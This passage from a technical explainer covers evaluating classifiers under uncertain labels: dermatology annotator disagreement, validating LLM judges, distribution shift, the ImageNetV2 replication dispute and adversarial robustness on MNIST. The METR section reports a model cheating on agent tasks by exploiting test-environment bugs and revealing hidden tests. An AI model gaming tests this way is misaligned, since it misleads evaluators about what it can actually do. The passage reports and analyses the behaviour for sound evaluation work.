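*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder case, in which each annotator gives a ranked list instead of one label. Dermatologists looked at photographs of a skin problem and listed which of 419 conditions it might be, in order of likelihood and with ties allowed.

For one lesion, five of six dermatologists included melanoma in their ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and four included hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. The standard way to combine such lists gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third for third. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, hemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The usual evaluation then counts only hemangioma as correct. Two classifiers each suggested three conditions, and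 both included hemangioma, so both would get full marks even though only one included melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues keep the doubt by drawing 1,000 plausible sets of class probabilities for each case. A classifier's score is the share of draws in which its suggestions include the most likely condition. They use two ways of drawing:

- One scatters the draws around the shares that the points give.
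- The other, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a dermatologist's list as a series of picks. The chance of picking a condition next is proportional to its probability among the conditions not yet picked.

The classifier that left out melanoma scored 52% on this lesion with the points-based method and 70% with Plackett–Luce. The other classifier scored 99% and 100%, respectively.

The spread of the draws depends on the reliability, a number that represents how much the evaluator trusts the annotators. For an item with a 60/40 split, the points-based method puts orange first in about 69% of draws at a reliability of 5, 75% at 10 and 98% at 100. With unlimited reliability, orange always comes first, which is the assumption behind a plain majority vote. A classifier that answers "orange" gets these scores whether it gives orange a probability of 100% or 60%, because the rule uses only its top answer.

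On the full dataset, the accuracy of the classifiers' top three suggestions fell as the assumed reliability fell. Stutz and colleagues say that performance can change by "multiple percentage points" as a result. Even with reliability fixed at a middle value, they found that one classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. In at least a quarter of cases, the draws often disagreed about the most likely condition.

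They conclude that the usual evaluation severely overestimates performance. That depends on the annotators' true reliability, which they leave open because it is hard to measure. If an evaluator trusts good annotators too little, the sampled labels will often be wrong, and a classifier that gives the right diagnosis will lose points unfairly. It seems better to report scores over a range of reliabilities, as they do, and to check whether the same classifier scores highest at every level.

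Even a very reliable panel can be split. With thousands of annotators, orange would come first in practically every draw even if 40% of them said blue. Stutz and colleagues therefore also compared each classifier's top two or three conditions with the top two or three in each draw. Scores dropped sharply, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases uncertain, so a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" depends on who decides which cases are high-risk.

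The problem is much smaller for ordinary photographs. When Stutz and colleagues applied the method to the CIFAR-10H votes, the most likely class changed in more than 1% of draws for only 178 of the 10,000 images, or 1.8% (the paper says 0.2%). This still matters for comparing models, because new models were often improving on the previous best by less than 0.2%.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to rate another's output, for example as toxic or not toxic, and check its ratings against people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters consider more than one answer reasonable but the rating form lets them choose only one.

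Suppose ten raters all answer "no" when asked whether a remark is toxic, and all ten think "no" is the only reasonable answer. A second remark also gets ten "no" votes, but six of the raters think "yes" would have been reasonable too. A website that hides any remark for which at least half of raters find "yes" reasonable should hide the second remark and keep the first, but it can't distinguish the two using the votes alone.

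Forced choices can also make a good judge model score poorly. If people tend to answer "no" when both answers seem reasonable and the judge model outputs "yes", the two will usually disagree on such remarks, even when the model also rates both answers as reasonable. Another model that always outputs "no" will appear to agree with people on most of them.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable (a "response set"), or adding a "maybe" option for when both answers apply. They prove that when raters must pick a single answer, their choices aren't enough to work out how many would have accepted each one, even if the raters never make mistakes. They also show that two measures of agreement can rank judges in opposite orders unless one measure always rises when the other does.

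In their simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. Going from one rating to three also helped more than changing the measure of agreement. This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's advice to spend a fixed budget on more items, because the simulations added ratings without reducing the number of items.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The comparison may be biased in favour of response sets. In the earlier version's framework, the correct decision about an item depends on how many raters would include "toxic" in their response set. A website that hides whatever most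 people call toxic when forced to choose would have good reason to keep the forced-choice method.

### When nobody has settled what counts as success

Tests of AI agents sort each attempt into success or failure, and people can disagree about that boundary too. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

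In some attempts, the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. For example, it put code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
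| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it accounts for chance in the results but not for a different definition of success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the two higher estimates are far longer than most of the tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

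An attempt that involves cheating counts as a failure when the claim is about which tasks the model will finish within the rules. Applying the same rule to a claim about what the model is able to do may underestimate its ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Whether it could have is a hidden fact, which rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed could partly reveal.

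### Separating careless labels from real disagreement

When a team keeps disagreement in its labels, it could present the mistakes of badly trained annotators as a range of valid views. The pattern of votes offers a first check. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of mislabeling a clear item, independently of the others. At least four of ten annotators would then be wrong on only about one clear item in 1,000. If 200 items in 1,000 split six to four, independent mistakes can't be the main reason. A confusing instruction still could be, because it would mislead many annotators on the same items.

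The evaluator has to go back to the annotators to find out more. Guerdan and colleagues define a rater's real view as the set of answers the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. Someone who gives a different answer a week later, with no new information, either slipped or had no settled view. Asking for reasons also helps. Gala recommends two projects on this problem. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators explain their labels for pairs of sentences and later judge whether each label and explanation was valid, including their own. A label later rejected by the annotator who gave it is probably a mistake, while two different labels that are both judged valid suggest real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate differences between groups of people from random noise.

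The instructions for a label audit should likewise tell checkers to mark an error only if the label is wrong, not merely because the case is ambiguous. Using several checkers makes it less likely that one person's opinion on an ambiguous case will count as an error. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) relied on confirmation by multiple dermatologists to estimate the share of wrong labels in six collections of skin images. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of their most disputed cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that better-trained annotators would not have removed most of the doubt.

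More detailed instructions usually reduce disagreement, whatever its cause. Gala quotes a 2015 article arguing that they do this by forcing annotators into choices they may not believe in, without improving the labels. That seems right when the instructions hide a lack of evidence, as with a rule to call every blurred mole harmless. The argument is less convincing when the task needs a convention. If the factory decides that striped items go in the orange bin, annotators who follow the rule are applying the definition correctly.

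As with classifiers, random mistakes in the labels distort a comparison of judges less than they distort an estimate of, for example, how much content is toxic. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if raters err more often in one direction. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, raters' answers differed from their real views 30% of the time, yet this affected the choice of judge less than making raters pick a single label did.

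None of these checks is possible if a dataset contains only the final label. The collection of skin photographs behind the 78-case benchmark keeps each dermatologist's diagnoses and stated confidence. Gala also describes TUBcertainty, for which more than 100 people marked objects in murky underwater images. Their stated confidence was unreliable and depended heavily on what they already knew, so it can't replace several people's votes.

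*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated dermatologists' individual labels for a set of skin images because the real ones were not public. The simulation used known rates of confusion between diagnoses, so every image with the same diagnosis had the same chance of disagreement, and a textbook melanoma was treated as just as ambiguous as a borderline one.

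## Checking whether test results still hold on deployment data

A test score describes the items tested, so even with correct labels and a sensible scoring rule, it may not hold next month, in another hospital or with another supplier's stock. The evaluator often has only the old results and new inputs without labels, and has to work out from these what has changed and how much it matters.

### Three kinds of change

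Changes in the data differ in what they do to the class probability of a given input.

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs the classifier receives, but not the probability of each class given an input. Suppose the factory buys faded stock, so that 600 readings in 1,000 are grey instead of 200, and 60% of the grey items are still orange. The old rule is still the best one, but its error rate rises from 8.8% to 24.4%.

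Under label shift, one class becomes more common while the items in each class look the same as before. This changes the probability that a grey item is orange, but the evaluator can calculate by how much.

Concept shift, or changed meaning, occurs when the same input comes to indicate a different class. No formula limits how the link between inputs and classes can change. A supplier might change its dyes so that most items that look grey are now blue, or the factory might decide that striped items belong in a different bin.

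These changes affect some measurements more than others. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered pixel values without changing what the pictures showed. They found that retrained models kept their ordinary accuracy but not their accuracy under deliberate attack.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

Suppose oranges fall from 52% of items to 20%. If orange and blue items each produce the three readings as often as they did in the original table, 1,000 new items look like this:

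| Reading | Orange items | Blue items | Share orange before | Share orange now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear orange | 152 | 7 | 99% | 96% |
| Grey | 46 | 133 | 60% | 26% |
| Clear blue | 2 | 660 | 1% | 0.2% |

The old rule still calls grey items orange and errs on 14.2% of the stream. The best rule now calls them blue and errs on 5.4%. The evaluator can find the new rule without retraining, by reweighting the old class probabilities:

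new P(k | x) = P(k | x) × w(k) / Σⱼ [P(j | x) × w(j)]

Here w(k) is the new share of class k divided by its old share. For orange, w is 0.20/0.52 = 0.385, and for blue it is 0.80/0.48 = 1.667. For a grey reading, the weighted values are 0.6 × 0.385 = 0.231 for orange and 0.4 × 1.667 = 0.667 for blue. Dividing 0.231 by their sum gives a 26% probability of orange.

The same weights give the new error rate if each old test item is counted w times instead of once. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes this method. The machine's 84 errors on blue items then count as 140 and its 4 errors on orange items as about 1.5, so the error rate is again 14.2%.

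If the new class shares are unknown, we can work them out from the readings. Orange items produce a clear orange reading 76.2% of the time, and blue items do so 0.8% of the time. If 15.9% of the new readings are clear orange, the share of orange items, q, must satisfy 0.762q + 0.008(1 − q) = 0.159, so q is 20%.

All of this assumes that each class still gives each reading as often as it did in testing. We can partly check this from the readings. In the test data, 23.1% of orange items and 16.7% of blue ones gave grey readings, so no mix of the two could make more than 23.1% of the stream grey. If 40% of the readings are grey, something other than the mix has changed. A share of 18% is consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it.

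### Why unlabelled inputs cannot show what changed

Suppose the sensor produces the same 400, 200 and 400 readings in two factories as it did in the original test. In the first factory, nothing has changed, and 120 of the 200 grey items are orange. In the second, a supplier has changed its dyes, and only 40 of the grey items are orange. The old rule makes 88 errors in the first factory and 168 in the second. As with the sensor whose wires might have been crossed, nobody could distinguish the two cases using unlabelled data, however much they collected.

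It may seem that only an unusual change like new dyes causes this trouble. But the problem remains even if the evaluator knows that either the class frequencies or the mix of inputs has changed, and nothing else. Take the new stream from the table above, with 159 clear orange, 179 grey and 662 clear blue readings:

| What changed | Grey items that are orange | Errors of the old rule | Errors if grey items go to blue |
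|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies only | 26% | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Mix of inputs only | 60% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

Switching grey items to blue cuts errors by more than half in one case and increases them by nearly half in the other.

Garg and colleagues build the same kind of example from two overlapping bell curves. They also prove that, without an assumption about the classifier, nobody can work out its error rate on deployment data unless the available facts determine the class probability of every input. With two classes, for example, someone who could work out the error rate of any rule could compare the rule that calls grey items orange with the rule that calls them blue. The difference between the two error rates would show how many grey items are orange. Estimating error in general is therefore as hard as finding the best rule.

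*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a popular method, reweighting old labelled examples to resemble the new inputs, can greatly improve the learned classifier on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the data available to the learner look the same for both tasks.

A few new labels can show whether the class frequencies changed or only the mix of inputs did. Among 30 grey items from the new stream, about 8 should be orange in the first case and about 18 in the second. Labelling some clear readings would also be wise, since their meaning may have changed too. Labelling 400 random items from the new stream would measure the overall error rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points, without assuming any particular kind of change.

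### What an estimate without labels has to assume

When new labels are too expensive, estimation is still possible under either of two sets of assumptions that Garg and colleagues give. The first, already used above, is that each class looks the same and only the class frequencies differ. The second is that every input keeps its class probability and the new stream contains no input that was impossible in the old one. Under the second set, the evaluator can weight each old test item by how much more or less common its input has become.

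Those weights are easy to calculate for three readings. Photographs almost never repeat, so the evaluator would have to estimate the weights with a model of how photographs are distributed, which may be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption of unchanged class probabilities "rather weak". It doesn't guarantee successful learning unless the old and new inputs are also similar and some rule available to the learner works well on both. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This result is less discouraging than it sounds because most of those examples can be unlabelled.

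These are worst cases, and a real task may be much easier. General guarantees also exist, but they tend to be loose. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound that adds two terms to the error on the old data, one for the difference between the old and new inputs and one for the difference in labelling. The old and new readings differ by 26.2 percentage points in total variation, which is the largest gap between the two streams in the share of readings that fall in any group. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 35%, while the real rate is 8.0%. Calculating the labelling term would require labels from the new stream.

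Garg and colleagues propose a more practical estimate based on the classifier's confidence. If the classifier errs on 10% of the test items, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 10% of test items fall below. The share of deployment items below that level is the estimated error rate in deployment. On natural variants of ImageNet, the best version of this method missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On four datasets where the deployment data contained new subtypes of the same classes, it missed by 6.6 to 18.3 points.

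This is useful evidence that many changes that occur in practice are mild enough for confidence to track errors. The impossibility result still applies, because the method would give the same estimate for both explanations in the last table and so would be wrong about at least one.

### When the training labels fit two rules equally well

It is most important that new inputs resemble old ones when the training data do not settle which class was intended. In an old and apparently untrue story, an image classifier was trained to find camouflaged tanks using pictures of tanks on sunny days and empty forests on overcast days, and it learned to recognise the weather instead.

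Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the story at Aligned AI, a company working on this kind of failure. They fine-tuned an existing image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and the resulting classifier separated the training pictures perfectly. When they tried it on unlabelled pictures where brightness and tanks were less closely linked, the clean separation disappeared, and most pictures on the "tank" side of the ranking had no tanks.

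Every training label was correct, and the pictures contained plenty of evidence about tanks. But "contains a tank" and "is bright" gave the same answer for every training picture, so the labels could not show which rule defined the class. A test set with the same pattern would not have exposed the problem, because both rules would score 100%. The meaning of the inputs hasn't changed, since a tank in the dark is still a tank, but the old data had no dark pictures of tanks. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* notes that training generally does not constrain a model's predictions away from its training data.

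To fix this, Aligned AI searched for a second rule that also fitted the labels, then showed a person the new pictures on which the two rules disagreed most. Leask and colleagues say that the two most extreme pictures were enough to show which rule was intended, and that the second classifier then sorted the new pictures correctly. However, they give no accuracy figures or details of the method, and they knew about the flaw before they started. Their report therefore demonstrates the problem well but is only weak evidence for the company's solution.

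Looking for disagreements doesn't depend on that method. If two rules for a two-class task disagree on 30% of deployment pictures, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those pictures. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one rule has an error rate of 15% or more. Labelling some of the disputed pictures would show which rule is worse. Both rules may still be wrong where they agree. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs (covered in "Deciding what to do with inputs the classifier cannot tell apart") can also find cases like the dark tanks.

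### When outcomes are visible only for some decisions

Labels collected in deployment can also mislead if they exist for only some of the classifier's decisions. In the original stream, the machine's overall error rate is 8.8%. If the factory inspected only the blue bin, it would find 4 orange items among 400 and estimate the error rate at 1%, while if it inspected only the orange bin, it would find 84 blue items among 600 and estimate 14%.

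Someone who monitors only one bin can even get the direction of change in the machine's overall error rate wrong. When oranges fall to 20% of the stream, the share of wrong items in the blue bin falls to about 0.2%, while the overall error rate rises to 14.2%.

The factory could open the other bin, but a lender usually can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Suppose a classifier approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The measured error rate is 5%, but it covers only the approved applicants. The classifier predicted that the other 400 would default, and it was wrong about any who would have repaid. The error rate across all 1,000 applicants could therefore be anything from 3% to 43%.

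How misleading the records can be depends on how the lender chose whom to approve. If approval depended only on the inputs that the classifier receives, the repayment rate among approved applicants with given inputs is correct for all applicants with those inputs. But the records contain nothing about the kinds of applicant that the lender always rejected, just as the tank pictures contained nothing about dark days.

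If approval also depended on information the classifier doesn't see, the default rate in the records can be misleading even for familiar inputs. Say 200 applicants have identical files, and a loan officer meets them all and approves 100. Of those, 10 default, but 40 of the rejected 100 would have defaulted too. The recorded default rate for this kind of file is 10%, but the true rate is 25%. A lender that replaced the officer with a classifier trained on these records might approve all 200, expecting 20 defaults and getting 50.

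The most direct solution is to approve a small random share of the applicants whom the classifier would reject. If the lender approves 20 of the 400 and 12 repay, then about 240 of the 400 would have repaid, and the overall error rate is about 27%. With only 20 loans, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18% to 36%, and the lender has paid for 8 extra defaults. Random decisions are less acceptable in medicine, where a wrong discharge can kill. The study of patients with internal bleeding in "Telling avoidable confusions from unavoidable ones" partly avoided the problem because hospital records showed which discharged patients came back.

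### Splitting a drop in accuracy into its causes

With labels from both the old and the new data, an evaluator can estimate how much of a change in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from changed meaning. The usual method calculates an intermediate error rate, which is what the classifier would have if the mix of inputs changed but each input kept its old chance of error. When oranges fall to 20% of items, the intermediate rate is the 8.0% from the earlier table:

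change in error = (8.0% − 8.8%) + (14.2% − 8.0%) = −0.8 + 6.2 = 5.4 points

The first bracket is the effect of changed inputs and the second is the effect of changed meaning. This split attributes all of the increase to changed meaning, although orange and blue items look exactly as they did before, because it has no separate term for changed class frequencies. An evaluator should check whether new class frequencies explain the result before concluding that the relationship between inputs and classes no longer holds.

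Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) extend this split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* to find groups of people for whom accuracy has fallen sharply and the variables that might explain the fall. They trained a model to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. Both changed inputs and changed meaning contributed. Accuracy fell by 19.4% for one group, which made up about half of the Louisiana data.

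The researchers then updated the model only for the affected group, using the demographic variables their method had picked out. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking, the model's score rose from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining it for everyone gave 73.0. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage of the narrower update could be due to chance.

Their second case shows that "changed meaning" can come from how data is extracted. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital lost 6.1% in accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The variable that best explained the loss was the number of emergency visits, which appeared under both changed inputs and changed meaning. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data counted those visits differently, which accounted for part of the apparent difference between the patients.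 After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any large group.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a stepwise version for credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether changed inputs do, and attributes the rest to deterioration of the model itself. The rest will also contain anything the earlier steps missed, which could include a change in whom the lender approved.

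*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses changed meaning more directly. Its method searches for the smallest set of variables whose role in the model has to change to recover the lost performance. It identified the right variables much better than other methods did, but the tests used partly artificial datasets where the researchers knew which variables had changed. The paper also cites earlier evidence that changed meaning was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real cases. If that is typical, methods that assume unchanged meaning will often fail in the cases where evaluators most need them.

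Monitoring the inputs alone is a poor substitute for these methods. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sorts eight prediction tasks on sales records into four where mainly the inputs had changed and four where the meaning had changed too. Five of the tasks scored 0.50 on its measure of how much the inputs had changed, although the meaning had also changed in two of them. Accuracy rose on six of the eight tasks, once by 63.4 percentage points, which according to the paper can happen when the new data favour the most common classes. Steady or rising accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the data have stayed the same.

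### How noisy votes exaggerated the ImageNetV2 drop

Label noise can create part of an apparent shift, as a dispute about ImageNet showed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. The models of the time scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The model that was most accurate on the old set scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on ImageNetV2.

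Recht and colleagues suspected that the models lost accuracy because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Such tuning would normally make the better models lose more accuracy than the others, but they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by matching the new photographs to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who pick a photograph when asked to find examples of its class. At least ten workers judged each photograph. When the researchers instead drew from the same pool only the photographs that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set, rather than 11.8 points lower. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs could therefore change average accuracy by about 14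 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They compare it to flipping many fair coins ten times each. About one in 1,000 will land heads every time and look identical to a coin that always lands heads. Similarly, some photographs in the new pool got a high selection frequency by luck. Fewer old photographs did, because an earlier round of voting had already removed most of the doubtful ones. So among photographs with the same measured frequency, those from the new pool were harder on average.

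In a simple model of this process, frequencies in the pool are spread evenly around 50% and n workers vote on each photograph. A share n/(n + 4) of the chosen photographs then resembles the original set, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers, only 71% of the chosen photographs would resemble the original set.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting the new photographs to match the old ones on these votes reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. With a statistical model that allowed for the noise remaining in 40 votes, the drop was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

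The figure depends on that model, and another standard correction left a drop of 4.6 points. The new experiment also screened its workers more strictly, which probably explains why both frequencies rose. But when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if their explanation is right.

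The models scored about 12 points lower on these photographs. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of the drop came from accidentally choosing harder photographs, so only the rest could reflect a failure on new photographs of equal difficulty.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop in accuracy to photographs with several valid labels. They tested 315 models, whose accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. On a measure of whether a model finds all the valid labels, the drop was 0 to 6 points, but this measure gives the few photographs with many labels, as a group, as much weight as the thousands with one.

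It isn't clear how much of this improvement is real, because different teams relabelled the two test sets under different rules. They gave more than one valid label to about 48% of the new photographs and 16% of the old ones. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier check by Shankar and others, based on 1,000 photographs from each set, which found more than one valid label for 34.4% of the new photographs and 30.0% of the old ones. If the relabelling of ImageNetV2 was more generous, it would have given models more ways to be right on the new photographs and made the drop look too small.

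## Checking whether an attack has changed the true class

The shifts described so far were accidental, but an attacker deliberately searches for input changes that make the classifier fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers, includes for comparison one ordinary network, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to zero when attacks may alter each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Counting all those failures as the network's errors assumes that each photograph still shows the same thing after the attack.

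### The standard test and its assumption

In the standard test, an attacker may change each test input in any way that stays within a perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8. An image passes only if the classifier gives it the original label under every allowed change. Robust accuracy is the share of images that pass:

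robust accuracy = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here x is the original image, y is its label, f is the classifier, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the radius. Researchers cannot try every possible change, so they either run strong attacks or prove that no allowed change makes f misclassify the image. Attacks can miss failures and so overestimate robust accuracy, while proofs usually succeed for only some of the images that f classifies correctly under every allowed change.

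The formula keeps the original label y however the picture is changed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust accuracy therefore measures how stable a classifier's answers are, not how often they are correct. The two are the same only if no allowed change alters the true class.

Suppose the factory defines an item's colour as the one that covers more than half of its surface, and an attacker may repaint up to 10% of the surface. An item that is 55% orange can become 45% orange, which makes it a blue item. The test still requires the answer "orange", so it counts a machine that correctly answers "blue" as fooled and passes one that wrongly answers "orange". If the attacker stops at exactly half, the item has no colour under the definition, but the test still requires "orange".

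Whether an attack changes the true class depends on what the attacker alters. If the attacker had tampered with the signal between the sensor and the machine, the item would still be orange and the original label would still be right, however large the change. Researchers usually take the true class of an altered photograph to be whatever people would say it shows. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does this, and its definition of an adversarial example requires the altered input to keep its true class and to remain something a person could classify. The standard test assumes both conditions without checking them.

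### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, checked these conditions with human volunteers. They distinguish two kinds of failure, both of which start from an input that the classifier gets right:

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, a change within the radius alters the classifier's answer. The definition assumes that the true class stays the same.
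- In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change within the radius alters the true class to another valid class, but the classifier's answer stays the same.

The standard test looks only for the first kind. If its assumption holds, the second kind can't occur within the radius.

Jacobsen and colleagues described invariance-based examples in 2019 without limiting the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because without one the attack is trivial when judged by the classifier's final answer, since an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with any picture of an 8 that the classifier labels a 3.

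### Turning one digit into another

The researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong resistance to large changes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so with a radius of 0.3 an attack can change each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the full range.

They drew 100 test digits at random. For each, a program searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, after trying small rotations and shifts that don't change the digit. The program then used this neighbour to alter the original towards the other class, staying within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the radius.

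Forty people then each classified 100 images, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an image as having changed class only if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so careless answers can't explain the results.

| Radius | How the images were altered | Images where people agreed on a new digit |
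|---|---|---|
| none | unaltered | 0% |
| 0.3 | by program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | by program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The program's rates are minimums, since it can miss changes that would work. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an image editor found far more of these changes than the program did. Most digits can therefore be changed to another class within that radius, and if an attacker is trying to do this, keeping the original label is usually a mistake.

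The team also tried limiting the number of altered pixels instead of how much each one changed. The program changed the class of 55 of the 100 digits, altering about 26 pixels on average. The paper reports that people kept the original label for 34 images and reached no agreement on 18. The three counts add up to 107, so at least one must be wrong. The images without agreement are still evidence of the test's other failure, in which an attack leaves a picture that people can't confidently classify.

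### A correct proof about the wrong label

In 2019, other researchers published an MNIST classifier with a proof that it would keep the correct test label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their altered digits. On the 100 altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 60% of the time (63% elsewhere in the paper). On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

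These figures are close to what a classifier would score if it always gave the original label. People chose a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so that classifier would get 63% and 12% right. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same on many images where it should have changed.

An undefended network did better than a defended one on the images whose class had changed. At radius 0.3, it agreed with people on 33% of them, while a network trained to resist attacks of that size agreed on none. These rates come from small subsets of the 100 images, so the exact values are uncertain. In a further series of networks, those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

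Such networks can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, and few lie between two classes, so a network can learn a rule that is stable over a wide range and still fits all the labels. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, and remains so under changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. As with the tanks photographed on sunny days, the labels fit both the intended rule and a simpler one. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, although those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

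MNIST radii are much larger than those used for photographs. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the same scale, roughly a tenth of the smaller MNIST radius. So the digit experiments show that a published robustness guarantee can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens for photographs.

### Why no single radius avoids both failures

The obvious response is to choose a smaller radius. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this can't fully solve the problem if distance doesn't match meaning. For each input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into another class:

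ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : the true class of x + δ is a valid class other than y }

Distance fails to match meaning when some harmless change is larger than ε*(x). In one illustration, a change to a photograph of a goldfinch replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Testing a classifier within a smaller radius doesn't show whether it can withstand the noise. A radius large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple, so a classifier can pass the test only by labeling the pineapple a goldfinch.

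The radius at which an attack can change the true class also differs between images. An attack can cover a small object in a large photograph with little change, so a radius that is safe for a close-up may be too large for a distant bird.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every picture of a goldfinch would be closer to any other picture of a goldfinch than to a picture of anything else, so one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every picture by its nearest neighbour.

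Muthukumar and colleagues propose an imperfect but more practical measure of the size of a change to a picture. They take the directions from the picture towards training pictures of other classes, and calculate how far the change goes in each direction relative to the distance at which the class is likely to change. The largest of these values is the size of the change. On ImageNet photographs, this gives low values to blur, noise and compression, even when they alter pixels a lot, and higher values to changes that replace the object. The measure's accuracy depends on which training pictures are available.

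Small radii can still be useful. If a radius is smaller than ε*(x) for every image in the test and leaves the images recognisable, any change of answer within it is a real error. A good result then shows that the classifier withstands those changes, though it may still fail on larger harmless ones.

### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

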